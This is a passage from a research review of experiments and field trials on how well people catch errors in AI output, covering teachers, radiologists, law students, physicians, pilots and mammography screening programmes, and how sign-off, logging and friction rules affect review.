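People also fail to correct each other's mistakes, so some of reviewers' failure to catch AI errors may have little to do with AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list stating which of the five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, so the proposed mark was always three points off. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague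 had proposed the mark and others that an AI system had.

When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too generous, final marks were about 1.9 points from the fair mark, and whether teachers thought the proposal came from a colleague or AI made no reliable difference.

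The label saying who had proposed a mark affected teachers less than the wrong mark itself. Even with a list of the right and wrong answers, teachers removed only about half of the error from a harsh mark and less than 40% from a generous one, whoever had supposedly proposed it. Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology deferred more to harsh AI marks, although Goulas and colleagues advise caution about comparing these groups.

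In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists give the final reading of mammograms after seeing marks made by either an AI system or a colleague. The odds that a radiologist corrected a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague. Radiologists corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew that the AI had done the first reading, compared with 13.6% when they did not know who had done it.

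The difference may be due to what the reviewers knew about the AI. Before they started, the radiologists received its accuracy figures and a page on its common failures, while the teachers knew only that an algorithm had proposed the mark. A declaration that AI was used may therefore help mainly those reviewers who know how the tool tends to go wrong. In a third experiment, which Sánchez describes, the same bad advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

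### Correct work that reviewers change

The mammography experiment by Sossavi and colleagues is unusually useful because both the detection rate and the false correction rate can be calculated from its published counts. These cover 1,760 second readings, one for each breast, and combine cases first read by the AI with cases first read by a person.

| First reading | Number | What the second reader changed |
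|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | Found 20 of them |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | Cancelled 193 |
| Correctly found no cancer | 998 | Raised 55 false alarms |
| Correctly found a cancer | 316 | Dismissed 13 |

The second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong readings (48%) and made 68 of 1,314 correct ones wrong (5%). This reduced the share of wrong readings from 25% to 17%. If second readers corrected and introduced errors at the same rates elsewhere, review would not reduce errors if fewer than about 10% of first readings were wrong.

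Most of the benefit came from cancelling false alarms. Reviewers found 20 cancers that the first reader had missed but dismissed 13 that the first reader had found, for a net gain of only seven. The AI was the first reader in all 13 cases. The radiologists cancelled 63% of the AI's false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits, which are easy to recognise, but only 21% of those over benign masses.

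Reviewers made a smaller net difference in a legal experiment. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond, as usually happens in Los Angeles debt collection cases. Since nobody argues the other side, court staff have to check the plaintiff's paperwork. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. It checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor sued within four years of the last payment, and for each one gives a verdict and quotes the passages it relied on.

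Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without an AI assistant, after 80 minutes of training. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The researchers planted no errors, so the students faced the mistakes the AI actually made.

Averaged over the seven requirements, the students alone were right 88.4% of the time, the AI alone 92.7%, and students with the AI 93.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the AI. Review reduced the AI's error rate only from 7.3% to 6.3%, although Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of its mistakes. If students caught at least half, the mistakes they missed would account for an error rate of at most about 3.7%. The students must have added the rest by rejecting at least about 3% of the AI's correct verdicts.

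With these rates, review breaks even at an AI error rate of roughly 5 to 6%, not far below GPT-4.1's. The assistant also helped students catch claims in which the creditor asked for more than it was entitled to. Students with the assistant rejected 17 of 18 such claims, compared with 11 of 18 for students without it.

Worledge and colleagues designed the assistant around quotations because earlier studies had found that evidence users can check reduces over-reliance, while free-form explanations can increase it. They suggest that AI is most helpful where checking an answer takes less time than finding one. Checking a quoted payment date against the original takes seconds, but there is no similarly quick way to check a drafted reply about a sick child. This may explain much of the difference between the law students and the primary care physicians.

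Similar figures for software would be useful, since engineers now spend much of their time approving code that AI agents wrote. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how developers review such code, finds that earlier research describes review activity, outcomes and project policies but offers limited insight into how individual reviewers judge a change. Nobody can say whether software engineers perform more like the physicians or the law students without an experiment that plants faults in AI-written code and counts how many of the faults reviewers find. Automated tests complicate the comparison because they catch many of the easier faults before anyone reads the code.

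### When the AI is better than its reviewer

As AI systems improve, more reviewers will have to judge work that is better than their own. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) gives an idea of what may happen then. Merali gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short tasks from their professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating supplier contracts. Each participant had access to one of 13 AI models or to none. Experts with over five years' experience then graded the work from 0 to 7.

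These participants were producing work and had no assigned role as reviewers. They could use the AI as much or as little as they liked, so the experiment tests a wider range of behaviour than sign-off involves.

On analytical tasks, professionals scored an average of 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whether they used an early model or one of the best. The weaker models scored between 3.3 and 3.7 alone, and people improved on their answers. The best models scored above 6 alone, so people who used them scored more than a point and a half lower than if they had submitted the model's answer unchanged. Newer models saved people time, about 8% for each year of progress, but the quality of the finished work stayed the same.

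Merali concludes that participants made the best answers worse, pulling them towards their own standard. Participants earned $15 per task and another $15 if the work scored at least 5, so anyone who recognised a very good answer had a reason to leave it alone. This suggests that many could not recognise one, rather than that they stopped when the work seemed good enough.

A less worrying explanation is that some participants may never have had an answer as good as the models' own to edit. The researchers scored the models on answers collected separately, whereas a participant might have asked a vague question or copied only part of the reply. The averages cannot show how much of the lost quality came from this and how much came from editing. A reviewer who receives a finished draft does not need to ask the right question, but still has to judge whether a change would be an improvement. The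 tasks were also short, and the participants used a text-only chatbot that could do much less than current AI agents.

Doctors showed a similar pattern in a trial that Sánchez describes. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that combining people and AI improved results when people were the more accurate of the two, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Medical Economics describes the same pattern and mentions a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone. The default-judgment experiment is a partial exception. The AI was more accurate than the students on all seven requirements, but students with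 the AI did slightly better than the AI alone on six of them. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

People in these studies often trusted AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and also treated them as independent of their own reading, although both drew on the same image. Their performance did improve when they had patient information that the AI lacked. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too weakly to the AI's predictions, but also made less effort themselves when the AI was confident.

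The same reviewer can therefore skip a check that would have found an error and also overrule the AI on a hunch. Telling people to trust AI less would make them overrule it on hunches more often. The radiologists' use of patient information suggests a better role for a signer who is less accurate than the AI: checking its output against facts the AI did not have.

### Whether working professionals are more careful

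One objection is that these experiments underestimate how often reviewers catch errors at work, because participants had little reason to be careful. No patient received the physicians' replies, and the teachers' reward for completing the survey was a €0.50 donation to charity. A doctor at work could harm someone and lose their licence. Researchers who plant errors may also choose mistakes that real AI systems seldom make.

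On the other hand, the AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than a tool in routine use should be. That ought to keep reviewers alert, so the experiments may overstate how often reviewers would catch errors in practice.

| Reviewers | AI outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians checking replies to patients | 22% | About 33% |
| Radiologists given made-up AI ratings | 30% | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
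| Screening readers using AI marks | 47% | 39% |
| Physicians in simulated consultations | 36% | At most 43% |
| Law students checking default judgments | 7% | More than half |

The law students did best although they encountered the fewest errors. The tasks differ too much to show that rare errors don't reduce vigilance, but the comparison suggests that ease of checking can matter more than how often errors occur. Sossavi and colleagues warn that readers may be more vigilant when a set of cases contains many cancers than they would be in ordinary screening, and they caution against treating their correction rates as estimates for real programmes.

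Professionals at work also have less time than the law students, who had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit list of requirements. Research attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes per case on average and have no standard checklist of this kind.

Worledge and colleagues audited 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment from the court's records and found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as a claim filed too late. The court had granted all 92, including those six. In the experiment, law students without AI rejected 73% of cases with such defects, even though they had less experience than the court staff and were deciding simulated cases rather than real people's debts.

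The comparison covers only six cases, and the court was not reviewing AI output. The students also rejected 18% of cases that had no such defect, so part of their higher detection rate came from suspicion rather than skill. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that professional responsibility alone brings detection rates close to 100%.

Experience with a particular tool could help working professionals learn where it tends to fail, which a short experiment can't reproduce. It could also make them complacent. In an editorial quoted by Hall on the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that readers used to a good AI system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of cases.

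Radiologists in the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues wrongly changed 5% of the correct outputs they reviewed. At that rate, even a reviewer who catches every error would raise the share of wrong work from 2% to 4.9% if the tool is wrong 2% of the time. The high number of cancers in the experiment probably made the radiologists more willing to overturn correct readings, so the rate of false corrections may be lower in routine work.

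## Experiments that change responsibility, record-keeping or friction

Only a few experiments on people reviewing AI output change the rules of the review, and these come closest to testing a sign-off or logging requirement. Researchers told some participants that they would answer for the result or that the AI's finding would stay on file, or made disagreeing with the AI more work than accepting its output. Several of these experiments are small, and some of the most useful are older than today's AI systems.

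### Telling physicians that they are responsible

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 licensed physicians ten written cases each, adapted from China's medical licensing exam. For each case, they made a diagnosis and then saw a diagnosis and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the physicians could revise their own.

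Before starting, three of the four groups read and acknowledged a statement about who was responsible for the result. In one group, the physician bore all the responsibility. In another, the physician and the AI's developers shared it equally. In the third, a prompt about responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed, which Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility. The control group saw no statement. Each group of 24 physicians made 240 diagnoses.

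| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Number out of 240 | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 142 | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 143 | 0.19 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 119 | 0.38 |
| Prompt when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% | 172 | 0.04 |

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. The margin of error runs from about 9 points worse than the control group to 10 points better, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. If the true effect is near zero, the explanation could be that doctors normally answer for their diagnoses, so the control group probably assumed they were responsible without being told. Licensed professionals may likewise learn nothing new from a sign-off form with the words "I take full responsibility for this report".

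The shared-responsibility statement may have harmed physicians' performance. Their accuracy was almost ten points lower than the control group's, though a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the statement had no effect. The evidence of a mismatch between confidence and accuracy was much stronger. Liu and Wu suggest that physicians left part of the thinking to the AI, but the study did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

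The prompt on disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points, or 30 more correct diagnoses out of 240. Physicians in this group and those who shared responsibility both changed their minds after seeing the AI's advice more often than the control group did, and the groups' first diagnoses were about equally accurate. Deferring more to the AI therefore can't explain why the prompt group finished 22 points above the shared-responsibility group. Either the prompt helped physicians tell good advice from bad, or chance exaggerated the difference. Liu and Wu do not report how often the AI was right, so readers can't calculate a detection rate or a false correction rate.

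The results also call for caution because the cases were simulated, the participants knew which rule applied to them, and large effects in small groups often shrink when somebody repeats the experiment. Liu and Wu posted their analysis plan publicly before collecting data, but entered the trial in a clinical trial registry only afterwards. The journal's editor made an exception to its registration rule because the risk of bias seemed low, but still advised readers to assess claims of effectiveness carefully.

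The prompt also depends on a disagreement between the physician and the AI, so the physician has to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. A radiologist who starts by editing an AI-drafted report gives the software no independent finding to compare with its own. No prompt appears when the physician and the AI independently make the same mistake, which may be common. In the simulated primary care consultations, physicians who never saw the AI's wrong suggestion reached the same wrong diagnosis 40% of the time.

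### Accountability in flight simulators

Researchers asked similar questions about cockpit automation in the 1990s. In a typical experiment, students flew a simplified simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced most of the events that needed a response, but it sometimes failed to announce one or gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted. Missing an event because the aid didn't announce it is called an omission error, and following a wrong instruction from the aid is called a commission error.

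In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students who were told they would have to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of these errors. Both conditions are closer to outcome accountability than to process accountability, although most laboratory research on judgement favours process accountability. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from an experiment in which 52 students had to identify friends and enemies with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

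Professional pilots did not respond like this. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly computerised aircraft fly simulated routes and varied how accountable they were. This had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation made fewer errors, but a conscientious pilot would probably both say this and check more, whatever the experimenter had told them.

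The results for pilots and physicians fit the idea that instructions about responsibility matter most to people who had little of it before. A student in a laboratory has little reason to care about a missed gauge until told that they will have to explain it, whereas a pilot or doctor already risks losing their licence over a mistake. This pattern comes from only a handful of studies, and the experiments with professionals may have been too small to detect a modest effect. If the pattern holds, experiments on students will overstate the effect of a sign-off rule in a hospital or law firm.

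Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes another simulator experiment, which tested several measures that organisations commonly add to a review. In it, 144 students flew alone or in pairs. Some received only the usual instructions, which explained that they could check the aid's output. Others were told that they must check it. A third group was also told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. All the students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

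On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Neither a second person nor the word "Verify" made a detectable difference to either number.

| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check, and these are the errors people make | 2.59 |

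Only the last group did reliably better than the others, and its training had no effect on missed events. The events were easy to spot. In a companion experiment, students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of six events, while students with an aid missed 2.44 of the same six.

This is discouraging for policies that only order people to check. "You must verify all AI output" is close to the wording of many sign-off rules, and in this experiment it did not reliably reduce errors, even though participants could check by glancing at another part of the same screen. Training them on what kind of mistake to expect helped more, but it prevented only about a third of the commission errors. That is consistent with the trial in Pakistan, in which faulty advice still misled physicians who had 20 hours of AI training.

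The second person failed to help in this experiment, but the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to solve while helping to monitor the aid, and only the pilot could press the buttons. Many second reviewers are in a similar position, with their own work to finish and little say over the result. The experiment provides no evidence about second reviewers who have time to examine the work separately.

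### Keeping the AI's finding on file

Keeping a record of the AI's output may lead professionals to agree with it to protect themselves. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues (2023) tested this in a small experiment. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI the first time. In later sessions they saw results that they believed came from AI, but the researchers had written them and made 12 deliberately wrong. The researchers told the radiologists in one session that the results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would be deleted. One radiologist suspected the purpose of the experiment, so the analysis covers the other five.

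| Cases in which the AI was wrong | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients sent for a needless scan | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Patients with cancer not sent for a scan | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

When the results stayed on file, radiologists accepted more of the AI's false alarms, a statistically significant difference (p = .03). They also missed more of the cancers that the AI had missed, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .13).

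These percentages come from very few decisions. Five radiologists each read eight false alarms, for a total of 40 readings, so a difference of 5.5 points is about two readings. The difference in missed cancers is about one reading in 20. There seems to be no larger replication. The experiment is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it is too small to show how large the risk is.

The wrong AI result itself accounted for most of the increase in missed cancers. The share missed rose by 24 percentage points when radiologists saw a wrong result that they thought would be deleted, and by another six when they thought it would be kept. Outlining suspicious areas appeared to have a larger effect than keeping a record. In a final session, where results were kept and suspicious areas were outlined, radiologists missed 20.7% of these cancers instead of 33.0% (p = .04), although they were seeing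 the X-rays for the fourth time.

The effect of keeping records in practice could be larger or smaller than in the experiment. Nobody in the experiment could be sued, which should have made the record less frightening, but the experimenter read each AI result aloud to reinforce what would happen to it, whereas a hospital's software logs results silently. The comparison also covers only cases in which agreeing with the AI was a mistake, so it leaves out any cases in which the record stopped radiologists from overruling a correct AI finding.

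A later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues suggests why radiologists might worry about the record. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes how more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something. In the case about a missed brain bleed, 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

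A recorded AI warning makes a missed diagnosis much harder to defend in court, while a recorded all-clear makes it slightly easier. Radiologists get no similar legal benefit from correctly dismissing a false alarm, because a healthy patient has no reason to sue. The safest way to avoid a lawsuit is therefore to follow up everything the AI flags. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment moved in that direction, which would mean needless scans for patients.

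Information about the tool's reliability can change what jurors think. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clears were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein says that people are also more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict an AI system when they know it makes mistakes. An organisation that logs AI output might therefore reduce the pressure to agree with it by keeping the tool's measured error rate with the log. No one has tested whether this would change how radiologists behave. The participants also read a short description of a case and judged it individually, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides and has to reach a verdict together.

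### When disagreeing takes more work

Many review systems make it easier to accept an AI's output than to reject it. For example, a credit officer who must give a written reason for departing from an AI's score can avoid that work by following the score. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this unequal burden on 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

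The experiment varied three things independently. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, while the other half only had to mark it. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether first impressions of the AI would last. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The results come from the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

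Neither the first impressions nor the bonus meaningfully affected how well people reviewed the later figures. Participants who had to type a correction objected to fewer figures than those who only had to mark errors, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison, at 68% compared with 66%, but the two groups were equally accurate once Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants.

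The paper's abstract accurately presents the extra work as a cause of missed errors, but the fall in false corrections matters too. Four in seven figures in this experiment were wrong, so a three-point fall in detection and a four-point fall in false corrections would leave accuracy unchanged. If reviewers changed by the same amounts when checking 1,000 figures from an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, they would miss three more of the 100 wrong figures and spoil 36 fewer of the 900 correct ones. Requiring a little paperwork for each objection could therefore be beneficial when the AI is accurate.

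That calculation depends on having many false corrections to prevent, and the experiment had unusually many. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Specialists would reject fewer correct figures, so the paperwork would help them less. It would also do harm if the missed errors were much more serious than the false corrections.

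The bonus's failure bears on whether stronger incentives produce better checking. The prize was small and most participants could not expect to win it, so a larger one might have worked. But Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants were already trying hard, and no bonus will help reviewers who lack the knowledge to recognise an error. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules.

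Among participants who had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, those with a less favourable view of it caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so other differences between sceptics and enthusiasts could explain the result. Still, it suggests that organisations may catch fewer errors if they give the job of checking AI to the people keenest on it.

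Beck and colleagues recommend splitting the task if having to make corrections discourages people from objecting. One group would judge whether the output is right, and another would fix what the first group rejected. Reviewers would then have the same amount of work whether they accepted or rejected the output.

### Written reasons that other people can see

The best evidence that written reasons can improve professional work comes from a trial that did not involve AI. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for coughs and colds, which antibiotics do not cure. Meeker and colleagues (2016) tried to reduce this at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. At some of the practices, a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections had to type a short justification, which went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the clinician left the box empty,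 a note that they had given no justification appeared there instead. A clinician who cancelled the prescription did not have to write anything.

Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2% at practices that required a written justification, and from 24.1% to 13.1% at practices with none of the trial's interventions. The requirement therefore reduced inappropriate prescribing by about seven percentage points more than would have happened anyway. Another group of practices got a pop-up that suggested other treatments but required no written response that others could see. Prescribing fell there too, but there was no clear evidence that the pop-up contributed. The written justification therefore probably did not work just by interrupting prescribers.

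The effect depended on the rule staying in place. In a follow-up by Linder and colleagues (2017), inappropriate prescribing at the practices that had required justifications rose from about 6% to about 10% in the year after the requirement ended. The clinicians already knew that these antibiotics were usually unnecessary. Having to justify their prescriptions made them act on that knowledge, and many stopped doing so when they no longer had to give a reason.

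In both experiments, the requirement moved people away from whichever choice required extra work. In the antibiotics trial, the researchers knew in advance which choice was wrong. They required clinicians to write reasons for that choice, and clinicians made it less often. The workers who had to type corrections to emissions figures also avoided the option with extra work, but avoiding it was only sometimes right. In AI review, people usually don't know in advance which choice is wrong, so the antibiotics trial alone doesn't show that reviewers of AI output should write reasons too.

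A rule that requires reasons only when reviewers override the AI should therefore produce more agreement, and a rule that requires them only when reviewers accept its output should produce more overrides. The better rule depends on whether mistaken overrides or mistaken approvals are more common and more harmful. A bank or hospital should require reasons for overrides if the AI is usually right and reviewers often make its work worse, and for approvals if reviewers accept its output too readily. Requiring reasons for both would remove the bias but add work, and the reasons given for routine approvals would probably soon become stock phrases.

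An organisation could also require reviewers to write about the kinds of output it has found unreliable from its own records, whatever they decide about them. For example, if a hospital found from its log that the software often misses small bleeds near the base of the skull, it could require a sentence on that area in every report where the software found nothing. This would come closest to the conditions of the antibiotics trial, in which the researchers already knew where the mistakes were.

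### Showing reviewers where to look

*Friction* is a deliberate step that makes people spend time or thought before they use an AI's output. Accenture, a consulting firm, and researchers at MIT tested one form of it on Accenture's research staff. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports the results. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (2024), by Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, gives the number of participants as 140. They had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles and could use as much or as little of a ChatGPT draft as they liked.

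One group received plain drafts. A second group received drafts with likely errors marked in orange and a list, in blue underneath, of things the prompt mentioned but the draft left out. A third group received all of this, plus purple highlighting on passages that matched reliable sources.

| Draft | Omissions detected | Extra time compared with a plain draft |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17% | – |
| Errors and omissions marked | 54% | No statistically significant difference |
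| Errors, omissions and confirmed passages marked | 48% | 43% on the first summary, 61% on the second |

People with plain drafts also missed more errors than those with highlighted ones, by 31% on the first summary and 10% on the second. Marking the confirmed passages added a lot of time with no visible gain. The purple text drew reviewers' limited attention to the parts that least needed it. However, the groups averaged fewer than 50 people, so the lighter highlighting may also have added some time that the trial was too small to detect.

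Calling this friction is slightly misleading, because the highlighting also showed participants where the problems probably were. A delay or a pop-up would only slow people down, so the trial is not evidence that those would help. More surprisingly, the groups whose drafts came with a list of missing material still missed about half of the omissions.

A real tool would also sometimes mark the wrong things. In this experiment, the researchers used both software and human work to produce the highlighting. They left some planted errors unmarked, but MIT Sloan Management Review does not give separate results for those errors, which would matter most. When NHS screening readers used software that marks suspicious areas, they recognised fewer of the cancers it left unmarked than they did without the software. Highlighting could have the same effect on text if people treat unmarked passages as checked.

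The final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's drafts. The three groups gave almost the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole quotes Gosline, the MIT researcher on the project, who reads this as a sign that people overestimate their ability to spot AI errors. It also means an organisation cannot find out whether a review aid works by asking the reviewers.

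### Signing before or after

A declaration relies on the idea that signing makes people more honest. For some years, simply moving the signature to the top of the form seemed to strengthen this effect. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people gave more truthful information if they signed before filling in a form than if they signed at the bottom afterwards. One of their experiments used mileage figures from customers of a car insurer. Several government agencies changed their forms in response.

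In 2020 the original researchers and others published six experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and signing first had no effect on honesty in any of them. In 2021 the researchers who write the blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that the insurance data had been fabricated, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

Moving the signature to the top of an AI declaration is therefore unlikely to achieve anything. The failed replications mainly compared two places to sign, so they do not show that signatures are useless. They also concern honesty about things that people already know, such as how far they have driven. That is relevant to a lawyer who has to declare whether they used a chatbot, but it has little to do with a radiologist who signs a wrong report without noticing the error.

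### Features that changed behaviour

Restating a duty did very little for professionals. Physicians told they were fully responsible performed about the same as those told nothing, and accountability instructions had no significant effect on the pilots. Among students in the simulator, an order to verify, a permanent reminder to verify and a busy second person all failed to reduce errors reliably. These measures are also the easiest to put in a policy, and they are all that a sign-off rule provides if it consists of a signature line and a sentence about checking.

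Requirements generally reduced errors when they gave reviewers information they could use, such as which passages were doubtful, which mistakes people tend to make with the tool, or whether their own diagnosis differed from the AI's. Comparing a prompt that appeared only when the reviewer and the AI disagreed with a "Verify" label that appeared on everything suggests that timing also matters, although the two experiments differed in many other ways. Liu and Wu warn that even a well-timed prompt may lose its effect as people get used to it, and ten cases are too few to test this.

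Other requirements made one decision more burdensome than another by adding typing, a visible explanation or a record that might later embarrass the reviewer. People then chose the more burdensome option less often. Whether the work improved depended on whether that option was usually the wrong one. To know this, the person who designs the rule has to measure both the detection rate and the false correction rate before deciding which option to make more burdensome.

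None of these experiments made the most basic comparison, between professionals who must review and sign AI-assisted work and professionals who may send it out as they see fit. The trial of the full-responsibility statement comes closest, but everyone in it had to make a diagnosis and look at the AI's advice, so nobody could skip the review. If a sign-off rule works mainly by getting people to open documents they would otherwise have forwarded unread, these experiments would not have detected the benefit.

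## Field trials of review in working organisations

In a field trial, an organisation randomly assigns its cases, or the staff who handle them, to different ways of working and compares the results. Some medical trials also follow patients long enough to find out which decisions were wrong.

Most published trials compare whole workflows, such as one reader against two, or a clinician with and without AI. In both groups, the same kind of professional makes the final decision and is accountable for it. Any benefit of the signature itself is therefore present in both groups, so the comparison can't measure it.

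### Fewer second readings in breast screening

Breast screening is a good setting for testing how much review is worthwhile, because many programmes already require two people to review every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of Germany's programme, describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, while programmes are short of radiologists.

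A Swedish trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need a second reader. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists without AI or to a four-step workflow with AI.

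1. The software examined the mammogram and gave it a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. A mammogram with a score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist. A mammogram with a score of 10 went to two.
3. The radiologists saw the score. If it was 8 or higher, they also saw marks on the suspicious areas.
4. The radiologists decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. The software could not clear anyone by itself.

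About 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. For every 100 women, standard practice takes 200 readings, while the trial's workflow takes about 110, with 90 women's mammograms read once and ten women's read twice. That is 45% fewer, close to the 44.3% reduction in the trial's interim analysis.

| Outcome | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
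|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Counting them is the best available measure of what screening missed. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new workflow if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result met that criterion. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as an established reduction, which is more than the data support.

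The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, so most of the improvement in sensitivity came from additional cancers found at screening. Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have caused symptoms after the follow-up ended, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, but detecting them raises sensitivity too. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), which is reassuring, but Gommers and colleagues only describe this difference and don't test it statistically.

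The trial is good evidence for selective review. The programme dropped the second reader for nine in ten mammograms, kept the second reader for the riskiest tenth, and found more cancers without more false alarms. In the laboratory, screening readers recognised fewer of the cancers that their software had missed. The same may have happened in Sweden, but not often enough to produce a detectable rise in interval cancers.

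A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so it does not support removing review altogether. The trial also gave radiologists AI and took away most second readings at the same time. A second reader might still have found more cancers among the low-scoring mammograms. Testing this would have required a third group in which two radiologists with AI read every mammogram.

Another Swedish study, by Dembrower and colleagues, comes closer to testing AI without a radiologist. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, two radiologists found 250, and the AI alone would have found 246. This suggests that the software can find cancers about as well as two radiologists, but the researchers calculated the AI-alone figure from a workflow in which radiologists also read the images, so nobody in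 the study depended on the AI alone.

### When the AI reviews the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians examine the patient and write the notes, and an AI tool called AI Consult checks their work, which reverses the usual roles. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and often work without a senior doctor to consult.

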